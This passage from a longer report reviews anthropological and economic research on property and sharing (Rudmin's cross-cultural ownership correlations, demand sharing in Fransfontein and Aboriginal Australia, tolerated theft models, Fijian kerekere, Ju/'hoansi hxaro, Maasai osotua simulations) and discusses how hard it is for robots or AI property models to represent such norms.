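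Objects can be ambiguous in the same way. A rowing boat lying upside down on a beach in January may be rubbish, a family's summer boat or the property of a fishing club. A log of who handled what, like the COOL robot's, would be empty in all three cases.

### What goes with private ownership

Private ownership plays a much larger part in some societies than in others. *Cross-Cultural Correlates of the Ownership of Private Property* (Rudmin, 2006) brings together five studies of what else societies with more private ownership have in common. Rudmin reanalysed databases in which Leo Simmons, Guy Swanson, George Murdock and Elizabeth Zelman had turned written ethnographies into numerical codes. The studies cover 510 societies in total and measure ownership in five ways.

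| Database | Societies with an ownership score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons, 1937 | 63 | Property in land and in objects |
| Simmons, 1945 | 55 | Property rights of old men or old women, whichever score is higher |
| Swanson, 1960 | 48 | Ownership of economically significant property |
| Murdock, 1967 | 459 | Inheritance of land and movable goods |
| Zelman, 1974 | 60 | Ownership and inheritance of land, and ownership of domestic animals |

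Rudmin used Kendall's correlation, which compares societies two at a time. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the society with more private ownership also has more of some other feature, and *D* the number in which it has less. Leaving ties aside, the correlation is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

For farming, τ with the 1937 ownership score is 0.30, so about 65 percent of such pairs go the same way and 35 percent go opposite ways. Across all five databases, private ownership tends to accompany farming (especially of grain), large domestic animals, permanent settlements, social classes and debt. It tends to be weaker where people live by hunting and gathering.

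Societies with communal land tend to have less private ownership, but the three correlations Rudmin gives are only −0.27, −0.33 and −0.48. They would be much closer to −1 if communal and private property excluded each other. Many societies evidently have both, as the Achuar do.

Private ownership is weaker where people abandon the houses of the dead, perhaps because this leaves less for heirs to inherit. The correlation is one of the stronger ones (−0.38 to −0.56). But the scores may overlook use-based ownership. Murdock's score measures only inheritance, so a household that can keep everyone else out of its garden but can't leave it to its children would seem to have little private property in land.

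Rudmin overstates how well he has ruled out chance. In the study of the 1945 data, 46 of 217 features passed his test, and he says it was unlikely that even one would pass by chance. His calculation treats his three ownership scores as independent, although they are correlated. But even if all three scores were identical, only about 22 features should pass by chance (5 percent in each direction), so there is probably a real pattern.

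The codes are a bigger worry than the statistics. A single score for a whole society hides any difference between how its gardens and its hunting grounds are owned. Many scores are also missing. For example, the 1945 data have no ownership score for the Jivaro, a name outsiders used for the group of peoples that includes the Achuar. Rudmin also found that he had once matched Simmons's Arawak, who lived near the coast, with a different Arawak people from the interior.

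Ethnographies can also be wrong. In *The Structure of San Property Relations*, Wilmsen rejects the once common picture of the San peoples of the Kalahari as nomads with no fixed ideas about land tenure. Anyone who codes a society from such a description will record that it had no property in land, which may be false.

### Was there ever primitive communism?

"Primitive communism" is the idea that people had no private property and gave food to whoever needed it until farming brought ownership. People usually associate the idea with Marx and Engels, but Conversable Economist's *Was Primitive Communism Ever Real* (2022) quotes the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who points out that Adam Smith proposed something similar.

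Singh calls the idea quite wrong, and *The Myth of Primitive Communism* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces much of his evidence. The Aché of Paraguay are famous for sharing food, and Kim Hill, an anthropologist who studied them, thinks they are probably the extreme case. Yet individual Aché owned their bows, axes and cooking tools, and meat became private once someone had handed it out. If Hill left his armadillo leg on a fern leaf while he went into the forest, anyone who took it was stealing. In the Andaman Islands, a man who found a tree suitable for a canoe told his group about it, and it was then his alone, though a stranger would have seen no difference between it and any other tree.

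These examples show that some foragers had private property, but not that foragers owned as much as farmers did. Singh cites an economist's estimate that more than 70 percent of hunter-gatherer societies recognised private ownership of "land or trees", but that figure could include societies where a man could own a tree while the ground around it was open to everyone. Rudmin's correlations between hunting and private ownership, which run from −0.29 to −0.37, are weak enough that many foragers could still have owned things.

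Rudmin also says that hunting and gathering peoples tend not to own land or goods privately, and that John Locke was therefore wrong to think that a hunter owns the deer he kills because he has put his labour into it. But none of the five ownership scores specifically measures who owns a deer after it is killed. Whitman (2024), a legal scholar at Yale, argues that early land rights were rights of use, which people received according to their rank, but that hunted prey was subject to an important form of ownership, as it is among the Achuar.

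Marginal Revolution concludes more broadly that there are "no major differences among peoples" in this respect. On this view, which comes from the economists Harold Demsetz and Yoram Barzel, people create property rights when a thing becomes valuable enough to make keeping others out worthwhile. If so, a robot would need to know the price of land more than local customs.

Tamboruna is a counterexample, at least so far. Only 2.6 hectares of old forest per household remain for new plots there, which should have made the resting plots more valuable and their owners' rights firmer. Araujo Raurau and Coomes found instead that private rights in these plots are weakening, and that the plots are becoming open to anyone who needs land and can work it. This is only one community in the middle of a dispute, and the families who take the plots may later defend them as their own. Still, a robot could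 not have predicted from scarcity alone whether private rights would strengthen or weaken.

### When a record allows only one owner

If a property model gives each thing exactly one owner, its probabilities for all possible owners must add up to one. If Tamboruna's 119 households all have equal rights in a stretch of forest, the model gives each household a probability of 1/119, or about 0.8 percent. That is far below any sensible cut-off for ownership, so a robot using the model would classify the forest as having no owner.

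A format that allows several owners would work for the cousins' drill but not for the forest. The system of Tan and colleagues could list all 119 households as owners with certainty. But it would record each household's ownership the same way it records Casey's ownership of the mug, so a robot might treat one family's permission as enough to fell the trees. Someone would also have to update the list whenever a couple formed a new household. COOL's label "shared" avoids the long list but doesn't specify who shares the forest, so it wouldn't distinguish a villager from a logging company.

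According to *A survey of property theory and tenure types*, ownership is a relation of A to B as against C, where A and C can each be a person or a group. A property model could store ownership in that form, with a rule for who belongs to each group and a separate entry for each of the five rights, including the condition that ends it. For an Achuar garden, one entry would record the household's right to exclude other villagers while it tends the garden. Another would record the community's right to exclude outsiders, even after the household has gone.

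A robot would have to ask many questions to fill in such a record. Hashimoto and colleagues' robot needed nearly one question per object just to learn the owners' names, and this record would add five rights for each object. Asking people for their general rules, such as how long a person keeps ownership of a resting plot, would be quicker. In Tamboruna, though, a young father and his great-uncle would give different answers.

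## Demand sharing and tolerated theft

A machine with a complete record of who holds which right in a thing can still wrongly predict what happens when somebody asks for it. Like the Achuar hunter with his meat, owners in many small-scale societies can't easily keep a goat or some tobacco to themselves, even though everyone knows whose it is.

### Asking as a right

*Demand sharing* is the transfer of goods in response to a request or claim that the holder can hardly refuse. In *A genealogy of 'demand sharing'*, Altman traces the term to a 1993 article by Nicolas Peterson, an anthropologist of Aboriginal Australia. Anthropologists had long described sharing among foragers as generosity that anticipated a return: a hunter who had a good day gave meat to those who had a bad one, and expected them to do the same later. Peterson and several others pointed out that the person who wanted the food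 often started the transfer.

*Reciprocity on Demand* (Schnegg, 2015) describes demand sharing in Fransfontein, a community of about 150 households in northwestern Namibia. Schnegg was helping a man named James slaughter a goat when a passing neighbour called out for meat. James put some of the innards in a plastic bag and handed them over without discussion. More often, a woman who has no sugar for the morning tea sends a child to another house with a container. The child says "Give me some sugar" without saying please or thank you. Sometimes nobody asks. A household cooking with two pots instead of one probably has meat, so a passer-by may sit nearby and chat until the food is ready, and by then the cook can't deny him a share.

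When Schnegg asked to whom one must give food, most people answered "To everyone." Standing partnerships such as *osotua* among the Maasai of East Africa are much narrower, since a person turns to particular partners. When a household gives a child sugar, no one says "thank you," which Schnegg takes as a sign that the sugar is in some sense communal. That seems too strong, because a villager can graze a cow on communal land without asking any one household, but the child has to ask for the sugar and a particular household has to hand it over.

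*Gifts Given, Gifts Taken* (Winterhalder, 1997) quotes a passage in which Peterson says that people in Aboriginal Australia learn from birth to value demands for food and to judge the state of a relationship from them. A flat refusal may therefore do the holder much more harm than losing the food would. Anthropologists first studied demand sharing among people who lived by hunting and gathering. Peterson's *On the persistence of sharing* discusses why the practice continues among Indigenous Australians long after hunting and gathering stopped being the basis of their livelihood.

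### How people refuse without saying no

Because refusing is so hard, people try not to have anything others can ask for. The Anbara of Arnhem Land in northern Australia praised generosity but grumbled about one another's stinginess and ingratitude. Winterhalder quotes another passage in which Peterson reports that the most effective defence against lazy or manipulative people was to eat while out collecting food, so that hard workers had already digested most of it by the time they got back to camp.

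*Evading Sharing Rules*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces a story about the anthropologist Fred Myers and the Pintupi, a people of Australia's Western Desert. A Pintupi man demanded cigarettes, and Myers reacted angrily. The man took no offence. He sympathised with Myers for having let people take advantage of him, and showed him how to hide a packet in his socks so that he could say he had none. He then gave Myers a packet and mentioned that he had several more buried near his camp. According to the post, people who intend to ask for things also hide what they have, to seem in need.

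People in Fransfontein hide their shopping, and the shops there wrap everything, even a packet of tea, in dark plastic. A woman named Tia buys from the expensive shop next door because the cheaper one is on the far side of the community and she would have to carry her groceries past everybody. Teachers and government employees shop in towns up to 150 kilometres away and keep their soap and deodorant in locked cupboards. Widlok (2023) observes in *Hide and Seek a Share* that hiding and sharing can also go together among the Haiǁom, a San people with a reputation for sharing a great deal.

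A person who says "I have none" avoids giving without disputing anyone's right to ask. A household robot could easily take away its owner's only polite way to refuse by answering truthfully when a neighbour asks whether there is any sugar.

### Hunters who do not control the meat

The anthropologist James Woodburn, who worked with the Hadza of Tanzania, drew the stronger conclusion from such cases that sharing among *immediate-return* foragers is not a form of exchange. In his terms, people in immediate-return societies eat most food within days of getting it and store little, while people in *delayed-return* societies wait months for a crop or years for a herd to grow. His argument, as Schnegg summarises it, is that a hunter has so little control over who gets the meat that giving it away can't entitle him to anything later.

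*To give and to give not* (Gurven, 2004) reviews reports on food transfers among 45 foraging and foraging-farming peoples, and many of the reports fit Woodburn's account. In some groups, the hunter hands over the animal for someone else to butcher. In others, rules assign particular cuts to particular classes of people. Hadza and Aché taboos keep hunters from eating portions of their own kills.

A hunter can lose control of his meat in camp without losing all his rights in it. Among the Hadza and several other peoples, others rarely criticise a hunter who eats the marrow and organs where the animal fell. In bundle-of-rights terms, he has a right of use in the bush and loses most of his right of exclusion when he brings the rest into camp. A property model that stores one owner and one set of permissions for each object could not represent a right that depends on where the object is.

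### Tolerated theft: a worked example

In the 1980s Nicholas Blurton Jones proposed an explanation that needs no sharing norm. In his model of *tolerated theft*, a holder lets others take goods because keeping them isn't worth the trouble of defending them. The idea applies best to food that comes in large, irregular packets, such as a big animal that one person kills while everyone else comes home with nothing.

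Suppose that *n* units of meat are worth √*n* to the person who has them, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A hunter has ten units and his neighbour has none. If the neighbour takes five, the hunter loses

$$\sqrt{10}-\sqrt{5}\approx 3.162-2.236\approx 0.93$$

and the neighbour gains

$$\sqrt{5}-\sqrt{0}\approx 2.24$$

The hunter should let the neighbour have the meat if keeping it would lead to losses of more than 0.93 in injuries, lost time and bad feeling. The neighbour would accept losses of up to 2.24 to get it, so the hunter has good reason to expect trouble from him.

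The model also predicts when the taking stops. Losing the fifth unit lowers the value of the hunter's meat by √6 − √5, or about 0.21, and gaining it raises the value of the neighbour's by √5 − √4, or about 0.24, so the neighbour still wants it slightly more. For a sixth unit these figures would be reversed, so the taking stops at five units each. The meat is then worth 4.47 to the two men together, compared with 3.16 when the hunter had all of it.

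Winterhalder, who made this argument with curves instead of numbers, adds that the neighbour may already have some food. If he has four units of roots, worth as much per unit as the meat, he and the hunter each have seven units once he has taken three. The outcome also depends on how many people turn up. If four people arrive with nothing, all five end up with two units each. The hunter loses 1.75 in value, and the visitors gain 1.41 each, or 5.66 together.

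Hillard Kaplan and Kim Hill tested the tolerated theft model in a well-known study of the Aché and thought their data ruled it out, mainly because hunters got less of the food than others did. But the model predicts that people will end up with equal amounts of food overall, so a hunter who already had plenty of other food would keep less than an equal share of his kill. Two of their other observations are harder to explain with the model. The Aché often saved food for people who were away and so couldn't threaten anyone, and the men who seemed best able to defend a large share did not get one.

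The model works only if each extra unit is worth less to its holder than the one before. If the hunter could sell all ten units at a fixed price, five units would be worth as much to him as to his neighbour, who would have no reason to fight harder for them. For the same reason, tolerated theft applies better to a stack of firewood or a third drill than to somebody's only drill.

It is also unclear what the model should count as a risk of defending meat. Fights over meat are too rare in camps to explain all the sharing, so Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, whom Winterhalder quotes, suggests including condemnation and perhaps ostracism among the threats. This makes the model more plausible for people but more dependent on norms. If a hunter gives up meat because the camp would condemn him for keeping it, the camp must already share the view that keeping it is wrong, and the model doesn't explain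 where that view came from.

Tolerated theft allows free riding, since someone who stays in camp can take as much as someone who hunted and failed. Blurton Jones's simulations suggested that full-time scroungers would be unlikely in small groups and more likely in larger ones. A scrounger would gain by persuading others to hunt, so he might praise successful hunters. Blurton Jones called the prestige these hunters received "a self-serving deceit".

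### Other reasons for giving food away

Researchers who study food sharing usually compare tolerated theft with three other explanations. The holder's motive or benefit differs in each, and Gurven derives different predictions from them.

| Explanation | Why the holder gives | What an observer should find |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated theft | Keeping the food would cost too much | Food goes to whoever needs it most, whatever they gave before |
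| Reciprocity | The recipient will give something back | Families that give more to each other get more from each other, and people cut off those who never give |
| Kin selection | The recipient shares the holder's genes | Close relatives get more than equally needy neighbours |
| Costly signalling | Giving advertises the holder's skill or strength | Holders give to a wide audience and don't resent those who never repay |

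Insurance is often the fifth explanation. A person who shares on good days can eat on bad ones. Suppose that two hunters each have an even chance of getting ten units or nothing on any day, independently of each other, and that value is again √*n*. A hunter who keeps everything gets an average value of 1.58. If the two always split the food evenly, his average rises to

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{10}+\tfrac12\sqrt{5}+\tfrac14\sqrt{0}\approx 1.91$$

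even though he eats no more meat over the year. But he gets the same 1.91 whether the two have a friendly agreement or each helps himself to half of whatever the other brings home. Evidence that sharing protects people from hunger therefore can't show why they share. Bird, Smith and Kushnick (2002), who tested the insurance idea among the Meriam of the Torres Strait, found that larger harvests were much more likely to leave the household in part. Tolerated theft would lead to the same result.

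Sharing may insure people better if they can sometimes refuse. Winterhalder describes Hegmon's simulation of Hopi maize farming in the American Southwest, in which harvests varied with rain, floods, hail and grasshoppers. Of the households that shared nothing, 46 percent survived for 20 years. When neighbours pooled everything and divided it equally, 73 percent survived. Survival was highest, at 92 percent, when each household met its own needs first and shared only the surplus, because households with just enough food no longer fell short when a few neighbours' harvests failed.

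Gurven found that hunters often had a say in where their food went, whereas tolerated theft alone would give them little say and leave them with no more than anyone else. A Hiwi or Aché family typically made up 3 to 5 percent of its settlement but kept at least 20 percent of the food it acquired. Yuqui hunters in Bolivia kept about 69 percent of their meat within the family. Close relatives also received more than other people among the Hiwi and the settled Aché, even after researchers accounted for how near they lived. On forest treks, however, close relatives of an Aché hunter were no likelier than others to get his meat or honey. The same people may thus share for different reasons in the forest and at home. *The Food Sharing Debate*, a field study from north-central Siberia, likewise examines kinship and reciprocity as separate systems within one region.

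Gurven also notes that several peoples, including the Batak of the Philippines, share with fewer households when food is scarce, although more people are hungry then. He takes this as evidence against tolerated theft, but it is weaker than he suggests because the holder is hungry too and loses more by giving food up. In the worked example, the holder loses 0.16 by giving up one unit out of ten, but 0.27 by giving up one out of four.

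A better way to separate reciprocity from tolerated theft is to check whether families that give more to a particular family also get more from it. Researchers have measured this in only eight of Gurven's groups, four of them in South America. The table shows some of the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

| People | What a hunter's family keeps | Correlation, all food | Correlation, meat |
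|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | Almost twice another family's share of large game | no figure | 0.46 |
| Yanomamo (Amazonia) | Twice another family's share | 0.16 to 0.50 | no figure |
| Hiwi (Venezuela) | At least 20% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Aché at a settlement | At least 20% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Aché on forest trips | No more than others | 0.26 | none |
| Meriam (Torres Strait) | no figure | 0.14 | 0.01 (turtle) |

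The Hadza figure is awkward for Woodburn, who used the Hadza as an example of sharing without exchange. Still, most of the correlations are modest. Gurven estimates that someone who gives away 1 percent of his production can expect only about 0.33 percent of the recipient's production in return. He also concedes that the figures can't show whether people give *because* they expect a return. For example, two families who camp next to each other might constantly take from each other without keeping count.

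Accounts also differ on what happens to people who don't contribute. Some groups have ridiculed, excluded or driven out stingy people, and Aché men once killed a hunter who grew fat without feeding his wife. But when an anthropologist asked the Batek of Malaysia why they didn't expel a lazy man who took more than he gave, they answered, "because he is a Batek".

Kristen Hawkes argued in 1993 that reciprocity could not explain why men hunt large animals. Since everyone eats a large kill whether or not they helped, she reasoned, hunting mainly benefits other people. She proposed that men hunt to win allies, deference and sexual partners by showing off, rather than to get meat. Her team's Hadza data gave the argument some appeal. A lone Hadza hunter killed a large animal only about once every 37 days, though on average he brought in two to four times as much meat as he could have got from small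 game.

Her critics thought this went too far. Winterhalder points out that a hunter may still do well out of a large animal after everyone has taken a share. In the worked example, the hunter who ended up with two units out of ten was still better off than if he had caught nothing. Peter Dwyer and Monica Minnegal tested the theory among the Kubo of New Guinea and found that the men it classed as show-offs did not have more surviving children. But Gurven reports that successful Meriam turtle hunters had more children than less successful hunters of the same age, so prestige may matter more in some places than in others.

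Gurven concludes that reciprocity is probably the main component of food sharing and that tolerated theft explains only some of it. Winterhalder combines the two, proposing that tolerated theft could have started regular sharing among people who lived together, and that reciprocity could then have taken over because it benefited everyone, though the threat of taking remained. The evidence fits such a mixture better than it fits any single explanation, but the proposed order is speculative, since nobody has watched one practice turn into the other.

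### What people say and what they do in Fransfontein

Schnegg's Namibian study recorded both the sharing rule and the actual transfers. Every morning for ten days in 2004, his team visited 62 households and asked what food and other goods they had given, received or requested in the past day. Of the 1,631 transactions recorded, 144 were demands that could not be met. Schnegg then set aside loans and analysed 1,087 transfers that people called *au*, which means giving, usually in response to a request. Milk and sugar each made up about 12 percent of these transfers, and most of the rest were other small necessities such as tea, tobacco and firewood.

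Goods mostly went back and forth between the same households. If people gave to everyone who asked, regardless of past sharing, goods should have travelled along many different paths. Among the 62 households, 125 pairs exchanged something, and in 55 of these pairs (44 percent) goods went both ways. Schnegg compared this with 10,000 random networks in which each household had as many givers and recipients as in the real one. The random networks had about seven two-way pairs on average, and none had as many as 55.

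An older woman named Olga explained how such ties break. Her neighbour Sarah saw that she had slaughtered a goat and demanded some, so Olga passed her a good fat piece over the fence. When Olga later ran out of sugar, Sarah gave her a little the first day but claimed to have none on the second. Olga had seen her cooking for visitors and was sure Sarah was lying. She didn't confront her, but she stopped sending a child to ask and decided to refuse Sarah's future demands.

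Olga did expect a return, even though people there say that one must give to everyone. Schnegg calls this pattern "reciprocity on demand". But his comparison with random networks probably exaggerates how much people keep track of who gave what, because the random networks ignored where people lived. Neighbours can see each other's pots, so they would often ask each other for things even if nobody remembered who gave last. Schnegg argues that giving to whoever asks can produce two-way ties in this way. The correlation he found between distance and transfers is only about 0.2, so living nearby is unlikely to fully explain these ties.

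If a conditioned model were told that it was in Fransfontein and that people there must give to anyone who asks, it would give Olga's sugar to Sarah. Olga would object, even though villagers did tell an anthropologist that this was the rule.

### An anthropological concept in Australian welfare policy

Governments have also acted on general descriptions of demand sharing. Altman notes in *Demand sharing and unsolicited giving* that Australian officials used Peterson's concept to help justify income quarantining in remote Aboriginal communities. This policy, which the government introduced in the Northern Territory in 2007, restricted half of people's regular welfare payments to food, rent and other essentials.

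Supporters of quarantining could argue that demand sharing stops some people from keeping money they need. If a mother can hardly refuse her relatives, the money for her children's food may pay for a cousin's drinking. Quarantining would work for her much like a locked cupboard in Fransfontein, because she can't hand over cash she doesn't have, and she can blame the government for not having it.

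Altman, a long-standing critic of quarantining, re-examined demand sharing with data on how people in Arnhem Land distributed game and income from art. He compared it with *unsolicited giving*, in which people give without being asked. If much of the giving is unsolicited, officials who treat every transfer as the result of pressure misunderstand where the money goes. Quarantining also restricts people whose relatives never press them, and it can weaken the insurance that sharing provides, because an aunt who can't give her nephew cash this week has a weaker claim on his pay next week.

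Altman's earlier fieldwork with the Gunwinggu, also in Arnhem Land, suggests that people there can sometimes restrain takers themselves. In a case that Gurven retells, two clusters of families agreed to share less food with a third cluster that wasn't producing enough. The third cluster then produced and shared more, and the others resumed normal relations. But this dispute was between groups of families over food, and a woman alone with a drunk relative on payday might have no such allies.

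The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often demands amount to coercion, which nobody can learn just from knowing that a community practises demand sharing. A voluntary scheme would avoid restricting people who don't want protection, but it would protect the mother less well, because her relatives could blame her for joining.

### Five acts that look alike

An observer who watches a visitor take the drill from the garage, or a woman leave a neighbour's yard with meat, could be seeing any of five acts.

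| Act | How it usually starts | Can the holder refuse? | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone takes a thing without a right to it | The taker avoids giving the holder a chance to | The holder wants it back, or wants the taker punished |
| Tolerated taking | Someone takes, or makes clear that he will | Yes, but a quarrel would cost more than the thing is worth | The holder may complain but lets it go |
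| Demand sharing | Someone asks, or makes his need obvious | Hardly, unless he can plausibly say he has none | The recipient keeps it, and may have to give when others ask |
| Gift | The holder offers | He was free not to offer | The recipient keeps it, and may give something later |
| Loan | Someone asks, or the holder offers | Often | The same thing comes back |

A camera records who moved what, and perhaps who was standing nearby. It can help identify a loan if it is still recording when the item is returned. A microphone would also record a spoken request, which helps distinguish demand sharing from a gift. Neither would identify sitting down beside a pot as a demand for food, or show what consequences the holder would have faced for refusing.

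Winterhalder warns that tolerated theft and reciprocity look nearly identical, even to anthropologists who live with the people they study. The same kinds of food change hands in the same ways, and the two differ mainly in whether the holder gives willingly and why. He suggests watching what the holder does before anyone arrives. A holder who can count on something in return should seek out as many recipients as possible, while one who expects to lose the food should avoid company. By this test, eating in the bush points to tolerated theft. But the people of Fransfontein hide their groceries and also keep up steady two-way exchanges with certain neighbours, so tolerated theft and reciprocity can occur in the same household.

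Another of Gurven's tests is whether sharing changes what people produce. It suggests tolerated theft if they stop pursuing a food because others take too much of it, and reciprocity if they start pursuing a food they would otherwise have ignored. Gurven cites reports that farming failed among the Hadza, Batek, Hiwi and Agta because others kept pressing the hardest workers to give away most of their crops. A robot could not learn this from seeing one basket of vegetables change hands, because it would have to watch a garden for at least a season.

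The absence of a complaint is an especially poor guide to whether taking something is allowed. Among the Siriono of Bolivia, old people sometimes stole food late at night and denied it. Nobody punished them, though others gossiped about them. The Kaingang of Brazil wanted to keep the peace, so they never confronted people who stole pine nuts. Tan and colleagues' robot learns what is forbidden when somebody objects. In either place it would hear no objection and might conclude that anyone may take the food, even though the people there considered it stealing.

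Written accounts record more of the motives than a camera does, but they often leave out what everyone present already knew. "Give me some sugar" from a child who doesn't say thank you looks like bad manners. Sarah's "I have none" looks like a statement of fact, and only Olga's account shows that it was a refusal. A language model trained mainly on American and European stories may miss both meanings, even if the text sets the conversation in Namibia.

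If a model can process the local language, the vocabulary can help it identify which things must be returned. People in Fransfontein use a separate word, *len*, for borrowing something that has to come back, usually a tool or a piece of equipment. English speakers also use "borrow" for a cup of sugar that nobody expects back. If a translator turned the child's request into "May I borrow some sugar?", a model that interpreted the words literally would record a debt that neither household recognizes.

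## Borrowing, asking and returning

Roman law had two names for a loan, depending on what the borrower had to give back. In a *commodatum*, the borrower returned the same object, which the lender owned throughout. In a *mutuum*, the borrower became the owner of what was lent, such as grain or coins, and owed the same amount of the same kind. An AI system that treated a *commodatum* as a *mutuum* might let a neighbour sell a borrowed drill as long as he bought another one.

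In a loan, the holder gives permission, the borrower may use the thing only for a certain time or purpose, and the borrower then returns it or an equivalent. All three parts vary between societies. The holder may hardly be able to refuse. The borrower may be free to keep the thing for months and then pass it on. The borrower may owe a quite different object in return, or nothing at all.

### Kerekere: asking relatives in Fiji

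*Kerekere and Indigenous Social Entrepreneurship* (Farrelly and Vudiniabola, 2013) describes the Fijian custom of *kerekere*, in which a person asks a relative for goods or services. Asking people who are not kin is shameful (*madua*). If a person refuses a relative, relatives may refuse him when he later needs help. The giver can expect something back eventually, but nobody fixes what or when.

The rules seem broader on Yasawa Island, which has about 1,200 people. According to the Human Generosity Project's *Fijians*, any person or group there may ask any other for almost anything, including money and land, if the asker is in need and the holder has enough. The holder then has to share, and one side often gives more than it gets. The two accounts may differ less than they appear to, since almost everyone in a small village is related in some way.

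Yasawans also respond to need when nobody asks. In *Structures of Sentiment*, Gervais (2013) had men in one village play games in which they could anonymously give money to men they knew or take it from them. Men in need received more and lost less, as did men the village regarded as chiefly.

Neither the law nor what people say is a good guide to how kerekere works in practice. When Farrelly and Vudiniabola wrote, Fijian law still prohibited people from acquiring more than 50 cents' worth of anything by kerekere, and people consistently ignored it. Farrelly did nine months of fieldwork in 2004 in the Boumā National Heritage Park, where villages run their own tourism businesses. One man told her that kerekere had no place in the business, but admitted that he had asked the managers for park money. He also said that when relatives asked him for a loan, he told them to keep the money.

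The businesses have tried to treat these requests more like loans. The treasurer of a forest walk gave his relatives money until there was none left. By 2006, a relative who wanted money had to repay it in taro tops, which the project planted and harvested. At a lodge in another village, a manager asked relatives to wait until the end of the year, and the villagers forced him out for not consulting them first. The lodge later called the payments loans and refused anyone who couldn't show the means to repay. A cousin who got $50 from the lodge could therefore owe $50, even though he might owe nothing definite for the same amount from a relative in the village.

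### Hxaro: gifts that travel on

The Ju/'hoansi, a San people of Botswana and Namibia, have a system of delayed exchange called *hxaro*. Partners give each other durable things such as beadwork, arrows, blankets and pots, but not food. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who studied hxaro from the 1970s, found that a return gift could come months or years later and did not have to match the first one closely.

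The recipient of a string of beads wears it for a while and then gives it to another partner. The beads don't go back to the giver, so this is not a loan in the Roman sense of *commodatum*, but the recipient isn't quite free to keep them either. Partners may ask each other for things they would like. Someone who keeps refusing, or never gives anything in return, risks losing the partner, which can be serious because in a bad season people stay with distant partners and live off the land there.

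### Osotua: help without debt

Maasai herders in Kenya and Tanzania have partnerships called *osotua*, the Maasai word for umbilical cord. Many begin as childhood friendships in which the children share food and swap small presents. Herders often look for partners who live where the land is different, so that one drought is less likely to ruin both. A partner may ask for livestock only when he needs it, and only as much as he needs. The other must give if he can without endangering his own family. Neither may speak of debt or payment, and the transfers need not balance even in the long run.

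The same herders also lend animals as *esile* ("debt"). The borrower owes an animal worth at least as much as the one he received, and his heirs owe it if he dies. A creditor who gives up on repayment can forgive the debt and from then on call the debtor *Pasile*, roughly "one whose debt I have forgiven", as a mild public reproach. The Samburu, a related people, avoid making such loans to brothers, in-laws and osotua partners because they couldn't argue with these people over repayment.

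A herder may also lend a neighbour a bull for breeding or a cow for her milk, or leave animals in somebody else's herd while continuing to own them. A model conditioned only on being among the Maasai therefore can't determine whether anyone owes a cow. It also needs information about how the two men are related and what they agreed.

People also apply the osotua rule more generously than they state it. In an experiment with hypothetical requests, Tanzanian Maasai generally agreed to give even when the asker's survival was not at risk, though they gave more when it was. A mathematical model of such partnerships may explain this. In it, refusing to help always harmed the person who refused in the long run, while a greedy request did little or no harm to anyone. Someone who can't tell whether a partner is really in need therefore does better to give.

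### Simulating the herds

Researchers have used computer simulations to compare transfers based on need, as in osotua, with transfers that create debts, as in esile. In one simulation, two families each start with 70 cattle and need at least 64 to live on. Herds grow by an average of 3.4 percent a year, to a maximum of 600. Each year, each family has a 10 percent chance of losing about 30 percent of its animals to drought or an epidemic. A family that stays below 64 for two years in a row drops out.

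Under both rules, a family asks for cattle when its herd falls below 64. Under the need-based rule, its partner gives as many as it asks for, as long as the partner keeps at least 64. Under the debt-keeping rule, the partner refuses if an old debt remains, and otherwise lends up to a set amount. The borrower repays when it can do so and still keep at least 64.

Suppose a family with 70 cattle loses 30 percent of them. It has 49 left and needs 15 more, which a partner with 90 can easily provide. If the 15 are a gift, the family can start rebuilding at once. If they are a loan, it has to hand over each year's growth, and at the average rate this takes

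$$\frac{15}{0.034\times 64}\approx 7\text{ years}$$

For all that time the herd stays close to the minimum. The chance of at least one more disaster in those seven years is

$$1-0.9^{7}\approx 0.52$$

and if it comes before the family has repaid everything, the partner won't lend again.

Over 10,000 runs, pairs that gave according to need kept their herds alive longest, debt-keeping pairs came second, and pairs that never helped each other came last. The partners' survival times were also more closely correlated under the need-based rule (0.54, against 0.40 for debt-keepers), as expected if they were sharing risk. Inequality was lowest under the need-based rule too, with a Gini index of 0.42, compared with 0.52 with debts and 0.58 with no transfers (0 means everyone has the same wealth).

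Need-based sharing had a smaller advantage in a later simulation of networks of 30 to 100 families over 100 years. When disasters seldom struck everyone at once, a randomly chosen need-based run did better than a randomly chosen debt-keeping run about 55 percent of the time with 30 families and 52 percent with 100, where 50 percent would mean no difference. When most disasters struck everyone together, the two rules did equally badly because nobody had cattle to give. Something like this happened to the Maasai in the late nineteenth century, when drought and disease destroyed so many herds that relations between groups collapsed into civil war.

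Under debt-keeping, borrowers can be refused a second loan and are drained by repaying the first, as in the example above. These problems seem more likely to explain the need-based rule's success than the researchers' own explanation, which is that debt-keepers cut off partners who haven't repaid after five years and so lose people who could have helped them later. Varying that waiting time from one year to 50 made little difference compared with the other settings, so it is probably not the main reason.

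Both rules also depend on people being willing to help. In the two-family simulation, neither consistently did better than no transfers unless families helped at least 80 percent of the time when they could. The simulated families also never lie about what they have. This is fairly realistic for cattle, which are hard to hide, but much less so for sugar in a locked cupboard. Among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders in Kenya, the number of animals in a man's herd had a correlation of 0.98 with the number he owned.

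Keeping track of debts still makes sense when people can predict what they will need. Ranchers in the American Southwest help one another round up cattle for branding and mostly expect the same amount of work in return. When a neighbour breaks a leg or dies, most help and expect only similar kindness if the same happens to them. The Maasai and people in the West thus both give according to need in some situations and keep track of debts in others.

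### What is known about industrial societies

No comparative survey seems to have measured what people in industrial countries may take without asking from their parents, their housemates or the office kitchen. The experiment with the strawberries and the newspaper tested how clues changed people's judgments, but not whether those judgments differ between countries. It is therefore unknown whether a Korean and a Dutch student would disagree about taking a flatmate's milk without asking, and a property model's confident answer for either of them would be a guess.

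The evidence is much better on what people do with things strangers have lost. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. An assistant would give the wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or police station, say he had found it in the street, and leave in a hurry. Each wallet was transparent and held a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's email address, and some also held the local equivalent of about $13. The researchers then waited to see whether the employee emailed the owner.

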